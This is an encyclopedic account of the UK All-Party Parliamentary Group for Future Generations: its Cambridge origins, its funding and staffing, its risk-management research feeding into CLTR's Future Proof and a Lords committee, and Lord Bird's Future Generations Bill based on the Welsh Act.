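# The UK All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations and its ties with CSER, CLTR and the Welsh Future Generations Commissioner

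## What the group is, and how Cambridge founded and staffed it

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is an informal group of members of both houses of the UK Parliament, from most parties, who share a concern for people not yet born. Students at the University of Cambridge founded it in October 2017 with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to the *Aims* page on its website, the group's purpose is to combat short-termism, which can push subjects such as climate change, public health trends and catastrophic risks off the political agenda. The group dropped off Parliament's register in March 2024 and returned in November 2025.

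### What an APPG can and cannot do

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) brings together MPs and peers, the members of the House of Lords, to focus on one topic. Registration gives a group duties but no powers. The rules on the form that the All-Party Parliamentary Health Group (2024) signed require every group, including those from the previous parliament, to hold an inaugural meeting in each new parliament, elect its officers there and apply for registration within 28 days.

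An APPG has no public budget and, unlike a select committee (an official committee of either house), cannot compel anyone to give evidence. It can invite ministers and experts to speak, run an inquiry with willing witnesses and publish the results. Its members can then apply for debates or introduce bills as individual parliamentarians.

Parliament doesn't pay for anyone to book an all-party group's rooms, invite its speakers or keep its membership list, so the more active groups rely on an outside secretariat, usually funded by charities or companies. Sam Hilton, who ran this group's secretariat from 2019, wrote in a comment under the first impact report of the APPG for Future Generations (2020) that the job was like being a personal assistant "but with a direction setting function". The staff drafted the letters, briefings and speaking notes that the parliamentarians used.

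CSER, one of three other bodies that recur in the group's history, studies risks that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024) describes influencing policy as an essential part of CSER's work. One of the centre's founders, the astronomer Lord Martin Rees, sits in the House of Lords.

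The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that published the 2021 report *Future Proof*. It advises governments on extreme risks from AI and biology and on risk management in general, according to Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. CLTR's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, both came from government posts and have profiles on CSER's website.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales oversees how Welsh public bodies meet their long-term duties under a 2015 Welsh law. Sophie Howe was the first commissioner. The office is still active and published its *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* in 2026.

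### The paper that proposed the group

The idea for the group came from a student research project by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan. They belonged to the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student body that CSER had helped create in 2016, and first presented the work at a CSER conference that year. In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, they asked how a political system could represent people who do not yet exist. The journal *Futures* published the paper in February 2018, four months after the group it recommended had met.

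They argued that governments tend to do too little about global risks because a country that spends money to reduce one bears the whole cost, while the benefit goes to the entire world, and much of it to people who cannot vote because they have not been born. They compared six of the institutions that several countries had set up to correct for this.

| Country | Institution | Years | What it could do |
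|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Committee for the Future | from 1993 | Research and advise, as a standing committee of 17 members of parliament |
| Israel | Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Propose bills and, in effect, veto them |
| Scotland | Futures Forum | from 2005 | Research and stimulate public debate |
| Hungary | Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Investigate complaints and take legal action over the environment |
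| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures | from 2009 | Research and train officials, from inside the Prime Minister's Office |
| Wales | Future Generations Commissioner | from 2016 | Review public bodies and make recommendations to them |

The two strongest of these did not last long. Israel's parliament let its commission end after one five-year term, citing cost, though members also felt it had too much authority to interfere in their work. Hungary's commissioner pursued more than 200 substantive cases a year and could call for environmentally damaging activities to stop. Then a new government wrote a new constitution, merged the post with three others and cut its powers and budget. Finland's committee, which had little formal power, had outlasted all the others on the list.

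Jones and colleagues saw a dilemma, because politicians abolish institutions strong enough to protect future people, and the ones they tolerate may be too weak to matter. They favoured feasible proposals because they believed that "a small step forward is better than no step at all", and accepted that critics might find these far too modest.

The evidence for the dilemma is fairly thin. It rests on two abolitions, and a British example in the same paper does not fit it well. The UK's Sustainable Development Commission could only analyse and advise, but this weakness did not protect it. The government easily abolished it in 2010 because no statute guaranteed its independence. Even a statute would have given it imperfect protection, since any British parliament can repeal the laws of an earlier one.

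CSER's summary of the paper lists five recommendations:

- an APPG on future generations;
- a legal duty to describe the long-term risks of every government bill in its explanatory notes;
- an expert advisory panel, which the existing futures research institutes would form together;
- intergenerational rights in any future British Bill of Rights;
- in the longer term, a select committee on future generations.

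The APPG came first because it could build the cross-party support that the more ambitious steps would need, and would give charities and campaigners a channel into Parliament. CSER said it chose an APPG because the group would have direct access to decision-makers while staying independent of the government. The paper warned that an APPG needs outside support to work well, and suggested that CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute, a similar centre at Oxford, might supply it.

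### The founding and the launch

CSER staff had advised the students during the research. Rios Rojas and colleagues recount that the staff then helped the students find sympathetic parliamentarians and people experienced in setting up such groups. Once enough MPs and peers had agreed, the organisers completed Parliament's standard form.

At the inaugural meeting the members elected Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, as chair and Bambos Charalambous, another Labour MP, as vice chair. The Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan and Lord Rees, one of CSER's founders, became officers. Rees told the meeting that most children born now will still be alive in the 22nd century. Two CSER researchers spoke after him. SJ Beard talked about the difficulty of regulating technologies such as AI before anyone knows their full potential, and Julius Weitzdörfer covered environmental regulation, horizon scanning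 and disaster planning.

CSER announced after the meeting that it would provide the secretariat "in the coming years". It also wrote that, to its knowledge, this was the first group of its kind founded by parliamentarians. In its notice of the public launch three months later, CSER credited Cambridge students with creating the group and said that students ran the secretariat, with CSER as host. Both accounts are true in a way, because only MPs and peers can form an APPG, but students had done most of the work of getting them to form this one.

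The group launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018, by which time seventeen other MPs and peers had joined Zeichner. The speakers included the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who supported the new group, and Marcel Szabo, a former Hungarian ombudsman for future generations. Angus Hanton, co-founder of the Intergenerational Foundation, a charity concerned with fairness between generations, attended and published a report the next day.

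Two of the speeches raised doubts about what a parliamentary group could do. Rees thought change was unlikely to start with politicians and would need a large public movement. APPGs work by cross-party agreement, but David Runciman, then head of politics at Cambridge, argued that a search for consensus would be drowned out because the most important decisions are always contentious.

Hanton also noticed that nobody mentioned housing, pensions or public debt, the usual subjects of British debate about fairness between generations. He attributed this to the organisers' wish to focus on future people rather than young ones, and noted that the Cambridge team's background was in threats to humanity's existence. Jones and colleagues had taken a broader view in their paper, suggesting that the cause could build on British discussion of the national debt.

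### From student volunteers to paid staff

Students and volunteers ran the group for about a year and a half. By March 2019 it had 23 parliamentarians on its list and held an event roughly every three months. The events drew many outside guests but few parliamentarians. But the volunteers had built good relations with Charalambous, who had become chair, and with the co-chair Lord Bird, founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, who was already planning a Future Generations Bill.

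In late 2018 the outgoing secretariat chose two successors, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, and arranged grants to pay them. Hilton later described the handover in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025). He had spent five years as a civil servant, partly on nuclear safety and financial stability, and had founded Effective Altruism London. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its supporters prioritise risks of human extinction. Baylon had worked in defence, foresight and think tanks, including on cyber security research at Chatham House. From March 2019 Hilton worked four days a week for the group and Baylon one. Natasha Brian joined them full time in spring 2020.

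Both Hilton and Baylon became research affiliates of CSER, formally linked to the centre but working mainly elsewhere. Hilton's CSER profile, for example, also lists him as director of research at Charity Entrepreneurship. The Centre for Policy Foresight, a think tank on global catastrophic risks, provides the secretariat, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*. That page lists Hilton and Baylon as the think tank's co-directors and describes the secretariat as working closely with CSER.

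CSER helped to found the group by advising the students and introducing them to parliamentarians. It hosted the secretariat in the student years and was still thanked for doing so in the 2020 impact report. It also gave Hilton and Baylon an affiliation, under which they wrote a paper on the UK's risk management. But the group was not an arm of CSER. Grants paid Hilton and Baylon's wages, and CSER's material help in the first paid year came in kind, with Rees acting as sponsoring peer and Haydn Belfield, a CSER staff member, giving some of his time.

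The distinction matters when CSER claims credit. In its submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, CSER listed the creation of the APPG among its effects on policy. That is reasonable for the founding, though it gives the students too little credit. It doesn't justify credit for what the group did later under staff whom CSER did not pay. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) also missed the distinction when it wrote about the new group in April 2018 and called Jones and her co-authors CSER researchers.

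### Money and members

The first fifteen months of paid work, from March 2019 to May 2020, cost about £38,000. Hilton received £29,250, Baylon received £7,300, and the rest went on travel, events and other costs. The APPG for Future Generations estimated that the same work would have cost about £80,000 at Hilton and Baylon's usual rates. The money came from four charitable funders: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

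Over the next thirteen months, to June 2021, spending rose to £63,500, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) names only the last two of those funders for this period. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $60,000, according to *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The secretariat also took donations from the public through Giving What We Can's *APPG for Future Generations* page.

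Staff roughly estimated that events and recruitment, which kept the group going, took 15 per cent of their time in the first period and 20 per cent in the second. Research and campaigns took well over half in both. Hilton thought one part-time employee could have kept up the events and membership. The rest of the money paid for policy work, so choosing that work largely determined what the secretariat did.

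Membership rose from 23 in March 2019 to 75 in April 2020, despite losses at the 2019 general election, and to 108 by the end of June 2021. Of those 108, 38 were Labour, 29 were Conservative and 19 were crossbenchers (peers without a party). Membership could mean little, since staff recruited people who had only attended an event or spoken in a relevant debate. Other figures from Brian and Hilton give a better idea of the group's real size. Median attendance at its events was 13 parliamentarians, and staff counted seven MPs as highly engaged.

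### Who set the agenda

The secretariat says on its website that it is independent of its funders. It says that the group's parliamentary members and the secretariat set the agenda, and that staff then look for funders who are keen to support it.

Hilton wrote in his 2025 retrospective that while he ran the secretariat, its work followed the members' interests but also matched his own, which were long-term decision-making in government, national risk management and pandemic preparedness. Money was short in early 2021, his attempt to raise funds for more policy research had failed, and he cut back to one day a week when another job came up. Brian left in March 2022. Baylon took over and was working full time by the end of that year. The topics moved towards her background in defence, Ukraine and scenario planning, and the group's publications from this period include a set of scenarios for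 Ukraine in 2040.

Hilton concluded that the change of staff greatly affected what the group worked on. He thought that funders close to effective altruism may for a while have paid for work that did not closely match their interests, and that he could have warned them of that risk more clearly.

If he is right, the funders were not directing the group and may not even have noticed that its priorities had changed. They influenced it through what they initially agreed to fund, and the failed fundraising of 2021 shows how much that could matter. The parliamentary members' influence is harder to judge. According to the website, they help set the agenda, and Hilton twice mentions their interests, but the group's priorities changed when its staff changed.

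### The lapse of 2024 and the return

By 2023 the secretariat was one person, Baylon, who had to stop work in early 2024. The group had no steady funding to hire cover, and it lost its registration in March. The 2020 impact report had already concluded that the group would probably not have survived the 2019 election without staff.

Politicians never turned on the group for growing too strong, which was the danger Jones and colleagues had built their proposal around. The group failed because of its need for outside support, which they had mentioned only briefly.

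Because of the gap, an inquiry into long-term policy-making remained an unpublished draft. The inquiry had taken a fifth of staff time in the first paid year and had heard from former heads of the civil service. At the end of 2025 Baylon was planning to rewrite the draft because much of it was out of date. Hilton believed that Giving What We Can had also redirected money from its donation page for the group to a general fund for reducing risks.

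Baylon began to rebuild the group in mid-2025. There had been a general election in the meantime, so it had to hold an inaugural meeting and elect officers like any new group. It was back on the register and holding events in November 2025, and in December it ran a joint event with a cross-party foresight group from the Ukrainian parliament. Hilton, who had left the project entirely by then, wrote that the group had new officers but did not name them.

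There is weak evidence that the group is on the 2026 register. *Communities of Inquiry across the Generations APPG*, a page on the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament, lists that group as missing from the register of 12 January 2026 and suggests the "Future Generations APPG" as an alternative. CSER's present role is even less clear. In November 2025 the group's website still described close work with CSER, but the same page listed Hilton as one of the two people running the secretariat.

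## How the group's risk research reached Future Proof and government

In 2019, Hilton and Baylon began asking civil servants how the UK prepares for disasters. According to the APPG's website, they interviewed a dozen current and former officials, mostly that year. CSER published the resulting paper, *Risk management in the UK*, on 12 November 2020, with a note that the opinions were the authors' own.

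Hilton and Baylon wrote the paper as CSER research affiliates, with extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and took some of the evidence from the group's unfinished inquiry into long-term policy-making. Charalambous and the Conservative MP Graham Stuart wrote forewords. The group launched the paper at an online event in February 2021. Brian and Hilton counted 23 parliamentarians there, plus a total of nine civil servants and parliamentary staff.

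### The flaws in the national risk assessment

Hilton and Baylon thought the UK managed risk well by international standards, but worried that the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's internal assessment of the main risks to the country, could miss some of the most serious ones. Hilton explained the problem in more detail to a House of Lords committee in February 2021, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*.

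Officials left a risk out of the NSRA if they judged it rarer than about once in 100,000 years, even though such an estimate may be little more than a guess for a new disease or technology. The NSRA also covered only the next two years, down from five before 2019, which excluded dangers that were unlikely at the time but growing. Officials relied heavily on recent events. They added volcanic ash in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although there was good evidence of a major eruption in the 1780s.

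Officials described each risk by its "reasonable worst-case scenario". Hilton argued that these partly reflected what the government could be expected to prepare for. He quoted the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that a bird flu that killed 60 per cent of its victims had seemed "almost unpreparable for", so planners used the 1918 flu instead. Planning a health service this way may be sensible, but the NSRA then used the scenarios to compare the size of different risks.

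The scoring also made large disasters look smaller. The NSRA rated impact from 1 to 5, and for deaths the upper limit of each band was five times that of the previous band. The right-hand column continues that pattern beyond the official cap.

| Score | Deaths on the NSRA's scale | Deaths if the pattern continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 9–40 | 9–40 |
| 3 | 41–200 | 41–200 |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 201–1,000 |
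| 5 | over 1,000 | 1,001–5,000 |
| 6 | none | 5,001–25,000 |
| 7 | none | 25,001–125,000 |
| 8 | none | 125,001–625,000 |

Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people in the UK when Hilton wrote, so he rated it 7 or 8 on a scale extended beyond 5. The actual scale stops at 5, so Covid-19 would get the same score as an accident that killed 1,001 people. Hilton accepted that the NSRA didn't ignore such disasters, but he thought the cap made it hard for policymakers to prepare for them.

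Hilton and Baylon took one example from the National Risk Register (NRR), the published version of the NSRA. The 2017 edition estimated that emerging infectious diseases, a category that would include Covid-19, could cause "up to 100 fatalities". Pandemic planning concentrated on influenza, and the influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Officials told Hilton and Baylon that the 2017 estimates had been justifiable at the time. Hilton disagreed, citing research and global risk reports from before 2018 which warned that diseases other than influenza could kill millions.

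Hindsight clearly influenced the choice of that example. But most of the interviews predated the pandemic, and the complaints about short time horizons and neglected risks don't depend on it.

### CLTR and *Future Proof*

CLTR's founders were CSER research affiliates too. Angus Mercer, a lawyer by training, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, according to his CSER profile. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the NSRA. CLTR's *About* page traces the think tank's origin to the short-termism that the group set out to combat.

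The APPG for Future Generations was probably working with CLTR by early 2020, when CLTR was almost certainly called Alpenglow. In its first impact report, the group wrote that Alpenglow was helping it to engage the government on risk management. The 2020 report lists "UK civil servants, CSER staff and Alpenglow" among those the secretariat had advised, and in the matching sentence a year later Brian and Hilton replaced Alpenglow with CLTR.

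In June 2021 CLTR published *Future Proof*, its plan for the government's next twelve months. The lead authors were Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. CSER lists eleven authors in all, including five CSER staff or affiliates and five staff from Ord's institute.

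Future Proof covers four policy areas: biosecurity, AI, the government's management of risk, and research funding. It largely leaves out climate change and nuclear security because these already received more attention. On biosecurity, it calls for one body to take responsibility for every kind of biological threat and for companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA.

Their main AI proposals were fairly cheap:

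- a government capacity to track AI progress, for £600,000 a year;
- a scheme to bring technical AI experts into government and Parliament, for £1.5 million a year;
- a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons;
- regular stress tests of AI systems throughout their use, for £200,000 a year;
- a definition of lethal autonomous weapons closer to that of other countries.

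They also asked for about £35 million a year of free computing power for AI safety research and socially beneficial uses of AI.

Hilton was the only credited contributor to the risk management chapter, and much of it follows his earlier paper with Baylon.

| Subject | 2020 paper | 2021 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that are hard to estimate | The NSRA neglects them and excludes low-probability and emerging risks | Same criticism |
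| Worst-case scenarios | Misleading, because they reflect what is reasonable to plan for | Confusing, because the definition is unclear |
| Lessons of Covid-19 | "Up to 100 fatalities" and no lockdown plan | Same two examples |
| Vulnerability | Use it more in assessing risks | Assess it regularly |
| Outside challenge | Consider an independent review of the whole NSRA | Create a National Extreme Risks Institute |
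| Accountability | Chief Risk Officer with a supporting unit | Chief Risk Officer with an office, within a larger system |
| Other countries | Spending targets and a network of risk officers | Same, plus a treaty and advance funding for crises |

Some of the new chapter repeats Hilton and Baylon's text nearly word for word, and in one place the copying introduced an error. Hilton and Baylon had correctly attributed the figure of 100 deaths to the "most recent" NRR, which was then the 2017 edition. The government published a new edition in late 2020, but Ord and colleagues still attributed the figure to the most recent one.

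The chapter added proposals for better protection of the electrical grid, a permanent team to look for weaknesses in the government's plans, and a lower Treasury discount rate, the rate at which officials reduce the value of future costs and benefits.

The definition of an extreme risk changed more. Hilton told the Lords that he meant events that could kill thousands, harm tens of thousands or do lasting damage. *Future Proof* uses the term for global threats, including existential risks and catastrophes that could kill a tenth of humanity. Many of the same reforms would help with both kinds of risk, but a government could adopt them to handle floods and ordinary epidemics better without doing much about the risks that most concerned CLTR.

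At least four of the seven people whose endorsements appear at the front of *Future Proof* already had some connection to the work. Wera Hobhouse was a vice-chair of the group, and Rees had co-founded CSER. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, was a visiting researcher there. Hilton and Baylon had quoted Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, in their 2020 paper. The acknowledgements include Tildy Stokes, whose role isn't given, and SJ Beard, who had spoken at the group's first meeting. Brian and Hilton count a launch of *Future Proof* among the group's 13 events of that period, but don't describe it.

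### Three lines of defence

The three lines of defence are a standard way for companies to manage risk. The people who run each part of the business are responsible for its risks, a central office checks how they manage those risks, and independent auditors check both. The six recommendations Hilton and Baylon made in 2020 include a Chief Risk Officer but not the whole structure. In his evidence to the Lords, Hilton described the structure as a lesson from the private sector.

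Ord (2021) proposed a detailed British version in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk*. The first line would be eight units inside departments, each with two to six civil servants. The second would be a Chief Risk Officer and supporting office, with the power to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account. The third would be an independent National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13.

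For example, a unit in the business department would prepare for solar storms and cyberattacks affecting the electrical grid. The Chief Risk Officer would check that the unit's plan was good enough and press the minister if it wasn't. The institute would look for mistakes that both had missed.

Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, with £4.12 million to run the three lines and £4.14 million for the Chief Risk Officer's first reforms. *Future Proof* gives the total as £8.3 million. Its description of the Chief Risk Officer's duties is almost identical to Ord's, so crediting the chapter to Hilton alone understates Ord's part. Ord had also borrowed from Hilton, using excerpts from Hilton and Baylon's paper as his account of what was wrong with British risk planning.

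Ord and colleagues considered the objection that the structure would create another isolated institution. They replied that the main problem was a lack of accountability, rather than of coordination, and proposed an oversight committee to bring the three lines together. They also mentioned a lighter option of giving the third line to the National Audit Office, but thought the office lacked expertise in extreme risks.

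### The Lords committee on risk

The group had meanwhile helped create a committee that would consider these ideas. In 2020 it and Rees, supported by 16 other members, campaigned for a House of Lords inquiry into how the UK prepares for risks beyond pandemics. Hilton worked for Rees on the campaign while writing the risk paper.

Hilton's 2025 retrospective dates the committee's confirmation to April 2020, which seems too early. On 13 July, Rees was still waiting to present his idea at the hearing on the House of Lords' *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020), where peers also heard bids for inquiries into sport and net zero. The Lords appointed the risk committee on 15 October. The group has a strong claim to credit for the committee because its own members proposed it. Its staff also believed that nobody else was calling for a general inquiry into risk management.

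The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses. Hilton, CSER and Ord sent written evidence, and Beard and two contributors to *Future Proof*, Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett, appeared in person. Three of the committee's twelve members, Rees, Browne and Lord Triesman (another visiting researcher), declared ties to CSER. Rees and Browne had endorsed *Future Proof* while the committee was still considering its recommendations.

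In December 2021 the House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It also wanted the NSRA to look five years ahead, present several scenarios for some risks and rate the country's vulnerability. Hilton had raised all these subjects, and the report's introduction repeats the figure of 100 deaths.

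The resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The overlap between the 2020 paper and *Future Proof* mostly shows that Hilton worked on both. The Lords committee was more independent, since it had nine members who declared no CSER tie and it took a great deal of other evidence. But "Chief Risk Officer" is a common job title in business, and a five-year horizon would restore the one that officials had dropped in 2019.

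The proposals also differ in detail. Ord wanted one office to oversee departments and a separate institute to audit them. The committee's single office would set standards and carry out audits, so its Chief Risk Officer would do much of the work Ord had given to the institute. In the passage leading up to this recommendation, the peers cited other witnesses, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the former minister Oliver Letwin, and did not mention Hilton or CSER. Letwin had, however, endorsed *Future Proof*.

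The group and CSER very likely helped put the subject before the committee, and their evidence may have strengthened a case others were also making. Nothing in the wording shows that the peers would have reached a different conclusion without that evidence.

### The promise to review risk assessment

In March 2021 the government promised "to review our approach to risk assessment" in its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. *Future Proof* cannot have caused this promise, because it came out three months later and welcomed a review of the NSRA that had already begun.

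There is stronger evidence that the earlier paper influenced government. Brian and Hilton report that in November 2020, the month the paper appeared, Cabinet Office staff privately committed by email to a review. Brian and Hilton believed that someone had passed the paper to John Bew, who led the Integrated Review, and the Deputy National Security Adviser later wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the Integrated Review. These officials had not written or endorsed the proposals, so their response is better evidence than similar wording in a friendly report. Still, a thank-you letter doesn't show that the work changed a decision, and the promise came so quickly that officials may already have been planning the review. The group's launch event came too late to have prompted the email.

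There is less evidence that *Future Proof* had a wider influence. In a 2021 speech inviting evidence for a new resilience strategy, the minister Penny Mordaunt mentioned CSER and Ord's institute. Brian and Hilton thought the speech reflected the report's central themes, but described their own role as unclear and probably small.

By December 2025 the results were modest. Hilton judged from the National Risk Register that risk assessment had noticeably improved. It was more detailed, relied less on reasonable worst-case scenarios and looked five years ahead for some risks. The register still omitted AI risk and very unlikely disasters such as supervolcanic eruptions, although the government discussed AI in other risk documents and funded AI safety research.

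Accountability had changed much less. The Cabinet Office had a new Head of Resilience, but the post had no statutory powers and did not oversee risk management across government. Hilton found no sign that ministers had kept a 2023 promise to open the NSRA to outside challenge, and no public change to the spending rules. In July 2025 the government again promised more external scrutiny, and at the end of that year Hilton was waiting to see whether it would follow through.

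### How Hilton divided the credit

The secretariat used two percentages to estimate its part in a policy change. The attribution share is its portion of the useful work that outside organisations did to bring the change about, so the organisations' attribution shares add up to 100 per cent. The counterfactual share is the chance that the change would not have happened without the secretariat. Counterfactual shares can add up to well over 100 per cent. If two groups do equal work and both are essential, each has an attribution share of 50 per cent and a counterfactual share of 100 per cent. If either could have succeeded alone, the attribution shares stay at 50 per cent, but both counterfactual shares fall to zero.

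| Risk work | 2021 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | High | Medium |
| Attribution share | 85% | 50% |
| Counterfactual share | 67% | 67% |

Hilton lowered the attribution share because CLTR and others had done so much to get the government to adopt the recommendations. He also lowered the impact rating, adding a question mark, because there had been useful improvements but fewer than he had hoped. The two estimates differ slightly in scope, since the 2021 figures cover only the promise to review risk assessment and the 2025 figures also cover the Lords committee.

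Neither share shows much about the role of civil servants. The attribution share excludes work inside government by definition, so the secretariat could score highly on a reform that officials had largely planned themselves. Brian and Hilton allowed for that possibility in the counterfactual share. Before writing the paper, the staff would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at under 10 per cent. They raised that estimate to about a third because the government had agreed so easily.

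Even so, 67 per cent seems high for the promised review. Covid-19 had publicly exposed the weaknesses of British risk planning, and the pressure on the government gave it good reason to look at the NSRA again. Hilton also found that other organisations continued the work after he stepped back, which suggests that some of them might have started it without him. The figure is easier to defend for the Lords committee, because the group's members proposed it and the staff knew of no one else asking for the same inquiry.

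## How the Welsh model reached Westminster and Scotland

The group's staff spent about a quarter of their time on a campaign for a UK law to protect future generations, according to both their impact reports. Wales had passed such a law in 2015, and Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, wanted the rest of the UK to copy it.

### What the Welsh Act does

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. Sophie Howe, the commissioner from 2016 to 2023, explained the Act to Scottish politicians at an online seminar in March 2022. Scotland's Futures Forum, the Scottish Parliament's think tank, published *Governing Now for Future Generations* (2022), an account of her talk.

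The Act sets seven long-term goals, including a prosperous, resilient, healthier and more equal Wales. Before choosing them, the Welsh Government asked people what kind of country they wanted to leave to their children and grandchildren. Each goal has a legal definition. A prosperous Wales, for example, is an innovative, productive and low-carbon society that recognises the limits of the global environment, so economic growth alone would not meet the goal.

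Every public body under the Act must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to all seven goals. It must also take account of five "ways of working", which Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, a briefing for the Welsh parliament, defines roughly as follows:

- long-term: balance today's needs against the ability to meet later ones;
- prevention: stop problems from starting or getting worse;
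- integration: consider how each objective affects the seven goals and the objectives of other bodies;
- collaboration: work with other organisations and departments;
- involvement: include the people affected, in all their diversity.

The Act covered 44 bodies when Howe spoke and 55 by June 2026, including the Welsh ministers, councils and health boards. The commissioner can advise these bodies, carry out research and recommend changes, which the bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow. Minnis thinks the commissioner's strongest power is to formally review how well a body protects future generations. Howe completed two of these reviews, one on public procurement and one on the Welsh Government.

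Howe's best-known case was a plan for 13 miles of new motorway to relieve congestion on the M4. She asked the Welsh Government how it had applied the Act and whether the road was consistent with a resilient, healthier and more equal Wales. A public inquiry recommended building the road, but the First Minister decided against it, giving more weight to the environmental arguments than the economic ones. Howe considered this the Act's first major win.

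Howe could not have stopped the road herself. The Act gave her the standing to ask awkward questions, but the First Minister made the decision, and he could have put the environment first without such a law. In a 2020 article for Rethinking Security, a security policy network, the group's parliamentary coordinator wrote that the First Minister had credited the Act, but Howe's account doesn't say this.

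When participants at the seminar asked how much power she had, Howe admitted that some of it was untested. She said the only real means of enforcement was judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. She thought the Act was most useful as the conscience of government. The Welsh budget had shown no shift in the Act's first few years, and the health service still had to meet short-term targets, such as waiting times, that were completely at odds with the Act. Howe also said that 54 per cent of her recommendations had ended up in the government's programme, though this did not guarantee that the government would carry them out.

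### Lord Bird's bill

Bird came to the Welsh Act through his work on poverty. He told the Lords that after years of helping homeless people, he was tired of dealing with problems after they occurred and wanted to prevent them (Parallel Parliament, 2019). After the Brexit referendum, the Welsh Assembly took an interest in his ideas about prevention. He learned of the new Act, began working with the Welsh commission and concluded that all he had to do was "turn the UK Welsh".

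So Bird had his own connection to Howe's office, and the group did not bring the Welsh model to Westminster. According to the group's first impact report, its staff helped draft the initial version of a bill based on the model, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2019 election. Bird reintroduced the bill in the new parliament. Charalambous, the group's chair, wrote in PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term* that the group had formally agreed at its annual meeting in February 2020 to support the campaign.

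CSER staff supported the bill too, according to the coordinator's article. In the Lords debate of March 2020, Lord Rees called for "cathedral thinking", a reference to the medieval builders who began work they would not live to see finished.

The 2021 version kept much of the Welsh structure but went further in several places (Bird, 2021, *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Explanatory Notes*).

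| Subject | Welsh Act | Bird's 2021 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Seven, fixed in law | Set after a public consultation and reviewed every five years |
| Ways of working | Five | Much the same five, plus resources for long-term planning and forecasting of emerging risks |
| Looking ahead | Report on likely trends after each Welsh election | Report on trends and risks over at least 25 years, after each general election or change of prime minister |
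| Guardian | One commissioner | Commission with an expert from each of the four nations |
| Enforcement | Recommendations, with judicial review as a last resort | Investigations, court orders and fines |
| Parliament | No new committee | Joint committee of MPs and peers to examine bills |

Bird proposed strong enforcement powers where Howe had found her own weakest. If a public body ignored its duties, the commission could investigate and then ask a court to order it to comply. Members of the public could also bring cases. In the paper that proposed the parliamentary group, Jones and colleagues had warned that politicians tend to abolish strong institutions of this kind. In this case, the government resisted creating one.

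The 25-year report had a different purpose from anything in the Welsh Act. It would have to cover global dangers and unlikely disasters with severe effects, and Bird wrote that it was meant to improve the country's preparedness for existential risk. He contrasted it with the National Risk Register, which looked only two years ahead. Hilton was making the same complaint about the government's risk assessment at the time. Hilton's team may well have suggested the clauses requiring the report, since it had helped with the first draft and the 25-year requirement was in the bill by July 2020, but no direct evidence shows who wrote them.

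A speech by Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP who was a vice-chair of the group, shows how the staff joined the two subjects. They drafted some words for her to use in the May 2021 debate on the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. Hobhouse named climate change, nuclear proliferation, future technologies and pandemics as growing risks. She told MPs that a wellbeing law would ensure "a national risk assessment looking forward over the next 25 years" after every election.

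### The redraft and the government's objections

Before the 2019 election, 350 candidates supported the campaign by pledging to back a Future Generations Bill, and 70 of them became MPs, including Boris Johnson. Labour and the Greens included such a bill in their manifestos. The staff thought they had probably contributed to this support but found it hard to judge.

Johnson's government nevertheless declined to support the bill in March 2020. In Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Debate* (2020), the minister Lord True objected to the bill's breadth and to creating a new public body, and was concerned about court action and the effect on companies. Because he said only that the government could not support the bill "as it stands", the group's staff thought an amended version might have a chance.

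Brian and Hilton report that the secretariat contributed significantly to the strategy for a redraft, which it hoped would appeal to a Parliament with a large Conservative majority. According to a House of Lords Library summary, the earlier version included a single commissioner, a duty on certain companies to report their effect on the wellbeing goals, and a duty on public bodies to consider those goals when buying goods and services. The new version replaced the commissioner with a commission and dropped both duties. It also included measures that could appeal to people worried about public money. Public bodies would have to report how much they spent on prevention, and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent fiscal forecaster, would advise the Treasury on long-term risks.

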